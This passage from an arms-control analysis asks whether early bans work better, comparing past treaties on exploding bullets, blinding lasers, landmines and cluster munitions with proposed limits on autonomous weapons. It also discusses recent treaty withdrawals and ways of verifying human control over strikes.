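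A group of like-minded states could instead negotiate a treaty on their own, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare such a "parallel process". Rauf expects governments to wait first to see whether the CCW makes progress in 2027 and 2028. The joint campaign for a treaty will also lose one of its leaders when Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026.

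Moving the talks out of the CCW would remove the veto, but some of the countries whose weapons matter most would probably not take part. Russia has called discussions elsewhere counterproductive, and India opposes parallel rules. South Korea and Japan want to keep the major military powers involved. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but has also warned against taking the issue out of the CCW, so talks elsewhere could not count on support from every state that wants a treaty.

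## What earlier weapons treaties suggest about timing

The ICRC warns that limits become much harder to set once a weapon has spread, and the delay in Geneva matters most if that is true. Earlier treaties provide a rough test. Governments banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers before armies had used either widely, but banned landmines and cluster munitions only after decades of use.

| Agreement | State of the weapon at the time | Who joined | What followed |
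|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | New and little used | Fewer than 20 governments, including the main European powers | Armies later fired exploding rounds at aircraft, but the rule against firing them at people survived |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Tested and close to mass production | More than 100 states, including the United States, Russia and China | No known large-scale use |
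| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | In use for decades | 162 states today, without the United States, Russia or China | Members destroyed over 55 million mines, and five states left |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | In use for decades | 112 states today, without the United States, Russia or China | Members destroyed 1.49 million munitions, and one state left |

### Exploding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons. It exploded when it hit something hard, and a version from 1867 also exploded in soft targets, including people. The Russian government did not want to use it on soldiers, or to let another army have it, so it invited other governments to St Petersburg. In 1868 they agreed not to use explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars with one another. They reasoned that an ordinary bullet already disables a soldier,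 so an explosion inside the wound adds suffering without any military benefit.

The signatories therefore gave up very little. In the First World War, armies found explosive and incendiary rounds useful against airships and balloons, and came to accept them for that purpose. The rule that the ICRC now considers customary is narrower than the original and forbids shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body. The ban has lasted more than 150 years, but mainly for a use that armies had not wanted when they agreed to it.

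### Blinding lasers

The military analyst William Arkin (1995) writes in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* that Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973. The ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that when Sweden and Switzerland tried again at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

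The ICRC began with four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. They studied whether armies were likely to get laser weapons, what the lasers did to eyes, how sudden blindness affected people, and how existing law applied. The experts disagreed about whether that law already prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but most of them favoured a new CCW protocol anyway. Governments are having the same argument about autonomous weapons today, and the laser case shows that they can agree on a treaty without settling it first.

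By January 1995 the United States was the only country whose delegation opposed having any protocol. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet saying it could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer treat the problem as distant. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in July. On September 1, three weeks before the CCW conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon changed its policy and backed a ban.

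Cornelio Sommaruga, then president of the ICRC, told governments there was still time to ban the lasers but "tomorrow it may be too late", Inter Press Service reported. Droege's remark about the genie is almost the same warning. The delegates adopted the protocol in October. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser just over a month after the Army awarded the first production contract, for 20 units.

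Governments acted early on anti-personnel lasers in the sense that armies did not yet depend on them, but engineers had already built them. The ICRC cited a trade journal's report that 1,100 of the lasers had gone into field tests by February 1993, and American troops took prototypes to the Gulf War without using them.

The protocol is also narrower than the ICRC's proposal, which would have banned blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device. The final text covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, and exempts incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment. The United States and Britain insisted on this exemption, partly to protect their own soldiers from war crimes charges after an accident. Campaigners objected that the text gave little protection to a soldier looking through a gunsight.

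Parts of the US military wanted blinding lasers, so a lack of demand doesn't fully explain the ban's success. William Arkin reports that the Army, the Marine Corps and US Special Operations Command had all drawn up requirements for small laser systems by 1992, although Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. Political leaders overruled those who wanted the lasers after a summer of argument, when only 20 were on order and there was little to give up.

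The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers deadlocked over landmines, its main business. Governments already had mines in their arsenals, whereas blinding lasers were only about to spread. Since the same governments negotiated over both weapons in the same weeks and under the same consensus rule, the different outcomes are probably the best historical evidence for the ICRC's claim about timing. They aren't conclusive, because many armies also considered mines more useful than blinding lasers.

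### Landmines and cluster munitions

The deadlock was short because supporters of a mine ban pursued one outside those talks. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, reports that 122 countries signed in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area and often leave some unexploded.

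Both bans came late but still achieved a lot. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles of anti-personnel mines, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Under the cluster munitions treaty, 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained 179 million bomblets, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). No member is confirmed to have used these weapons since joining.

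The largest military powers never joined either treaty, and much of the remaining harm occurs in countries outside them. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and about half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, according to figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Neither country is a member. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people that year, 927 of them in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine both use the weapon there, and neither has joined the treaty.

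The stigma has also not stopped other countries from making cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists evidence of production in nine countries outside the treaty, including China, India, Israel and Russia, and reports that the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to transfer such weapons to Ukraine.

### Why six withdrawals happened

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. The treaty's presidency called this the first time any state had withdrawn from a humanitarian disarmament treaty (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Statement of the President of the 12MSP on Lithuania's Deposit of Instrument*, 2024). In its official notice (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2024), the government said it had joined early in the hope that its neighbours would follow. Russia had instead invaded Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely there, so Lithuania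 wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools". It also argued that newer munitions were more precise and could destroy themselves if they failed to explode. Supporters of autonomous weapons make much the same argument about better technology.

Lithuania's government also gave practical reasons for leaving the cluster munitions treaty. It said that the weapons would nearly halve the cost of achieving the same effect and that the treaty restricted allied forces stationed in the country, according to L24's *The Government approves denunciation of the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. The ICRC responded that the withdrawal "weakens vital protections for civilians", Space War reported.

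Five states then left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026 and Poland on February 20. Four of the governments said in the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern border. Finland cited its defence needs in a worsening security environment. Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

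Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under both treaties a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the departing state is at war. Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the mine treaty, which Landmine Monitor (2025) called unlawful. The 2026 edition found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines. The wartime rule is meant to keep states bound when they are most tempted to break the treaty, but it also gives a government that fears a war a reason to leave before one starts. The CCW has a similar rule, with a year's notice, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would probably have the same problem.

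These withdrawals involve a small share of the members, all of them near Russia. They seem to have more to do with the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaties, than with when the treaties were written. An early ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure if Russia did not join. The laser protocol has not faced it, since Russia is a party and blinding lasers would do little to stop an invasion.

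### Early bans or unwanted weapons

The St Petersburg and laser bans suggest that early bans last, but armies also had less need for those weapons than for mines. Two other agreements help separate timing from usefulness. In 1899, when bombing from the air was hardly practical, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By the time they renewed it in 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and France, Germany and Russia stayed out. Although the ban came early, it failed once bombing from the air became useful, and both sides did it in the First World War.

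Great powers can still join a weapons treaty that comes late. The Chemical Weapons Convention came in 1993, almost eighty years after the first large gas attacks. The United States and Russia both joined it and destroyed their declared stockpiles, and by then each had other weapons it valued far more.

A weapon's usefulness explains this record better than the timing of its treaty. But the two are connected, because an army that has a weapon trains with it, writes plans around it and pays companies that want the orders to continue. In 1995 the Pentagon had to give up only 20 lasers on order. A government that waits until it has bought 200,000 autonomous drones will face far more opposition from its own officers and suppliers. The cases support a modest version of the ICRC's claim, that delay makes an agreement harder to reach but not impossible.

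Autonomous weapons aimed at people are at a similar stage to blinding lasers in 1995, with some evidence of testing but not of wide use. They are much more useful than the lasers were. Foot soldiers are a common target for drones in Ukraine, and a drone that could find them without a radio link would get around jamming. No defence official could honestly make Lodal's remark about these weapons. The ICRC's other proposed ban, on weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, is more likely to be adopted, but it might change less because commanders already have their own reasons not to want such weapons.

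### Banning a function instead of an object

A landmine is a physical object that a government can count, photograph and blow up. Autonomy is partly software, so a government that promised to give up autonomous drones but kept identical piloted ones might have nothing to destroy.

Much of the technology also has ordinary civilian uses. Hobby drones can already recognise a hiker and follow her with a camera, and the drones in Zaporizhzhia carried cheap commercial computers. The laser negotiators faced a milder version of this problem, because armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets. They solved it by banning only lasers designed to blind people, which worked reasonably well because such a weapon was usually a separate device. A drone built for a forbidden purpose can have all the same parts as one built for a permitted purpose.

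An army that owns piloted drones could make them autonomous with an update, so autonomous weapons might spread through existing arsenals much faster than mines did. But an army could also reverse the update and keep the drones, so joining a late treaty might cost a government less than scrapping a stockpile. Breaking the treaty would also be cheaper and harder to detect than rebuilding a stockpile.

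### Checking compliance

None of the four agreements in the table has a permanent inspectorate. Members of the mine treaty report every year on their stockpiles and clearance, and campaigners compare the reports with what they find on the ground. This exposes failures. For example, a United Nations (2025) document for the treaty's members records that Greece and Ukraine had not met their obligations to destroy stockpiles. This checking works because mines are objects that leave physical traces, but a crater does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

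Inspectors could examine the weapons themselves. They might check that a drone has an antenna for receiving abort orders, or test whether it attacks without human approval. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the permitted software and compare it with the software on randomly chosen weapons. But an army could load a different version after the inspectors left. It would also hesitate to show foreigners its code, because an enemy who understood how a weapon recognises targets could learn to deceive it. With machine learning, even full access to the code might not reveal what the weapon would do.

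The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies instead keep evidence of human control over each attack. A sealed recorder would store what the operator saw and the command they gave. The army would keep this file secret but would send a treaty body a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, and any later change to the file would produce a different hash. If investigators questioned a strike, the army would have to show them a file that matched the hash it had sent.

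This would make it difficult to invent an operator after a scandal, but it would not prove that the original recording was made honestly. An army could also leave its forbidden attacks out of the system. Investigators would then need other evidence that a strike had taken place and whose weapon was used, which is hard to get at a front where thousands of drones fly every day. A recording could also show an operator pressing a button without showing that he had looked at the target.

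The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial model, since its inspectors visit civilian factories whose chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Laboratories can identify chemicals by their residues, but a deleted program may leave no trace. Even with the convention's inspections, Syria used sarin after joining in 2013.

Limits on where armies may use a weapon and what it may target would be easier to check than a general duty of human control. If a treaty banned strikes on crowded cities by weapons without a working data link, investigators could often establish a violation from wreckage, video and witnesses. They would find it much harder to show that an operator had exercised too little judgement. A government worried about cheating would therefore have good reason to prefer limits on place and target.
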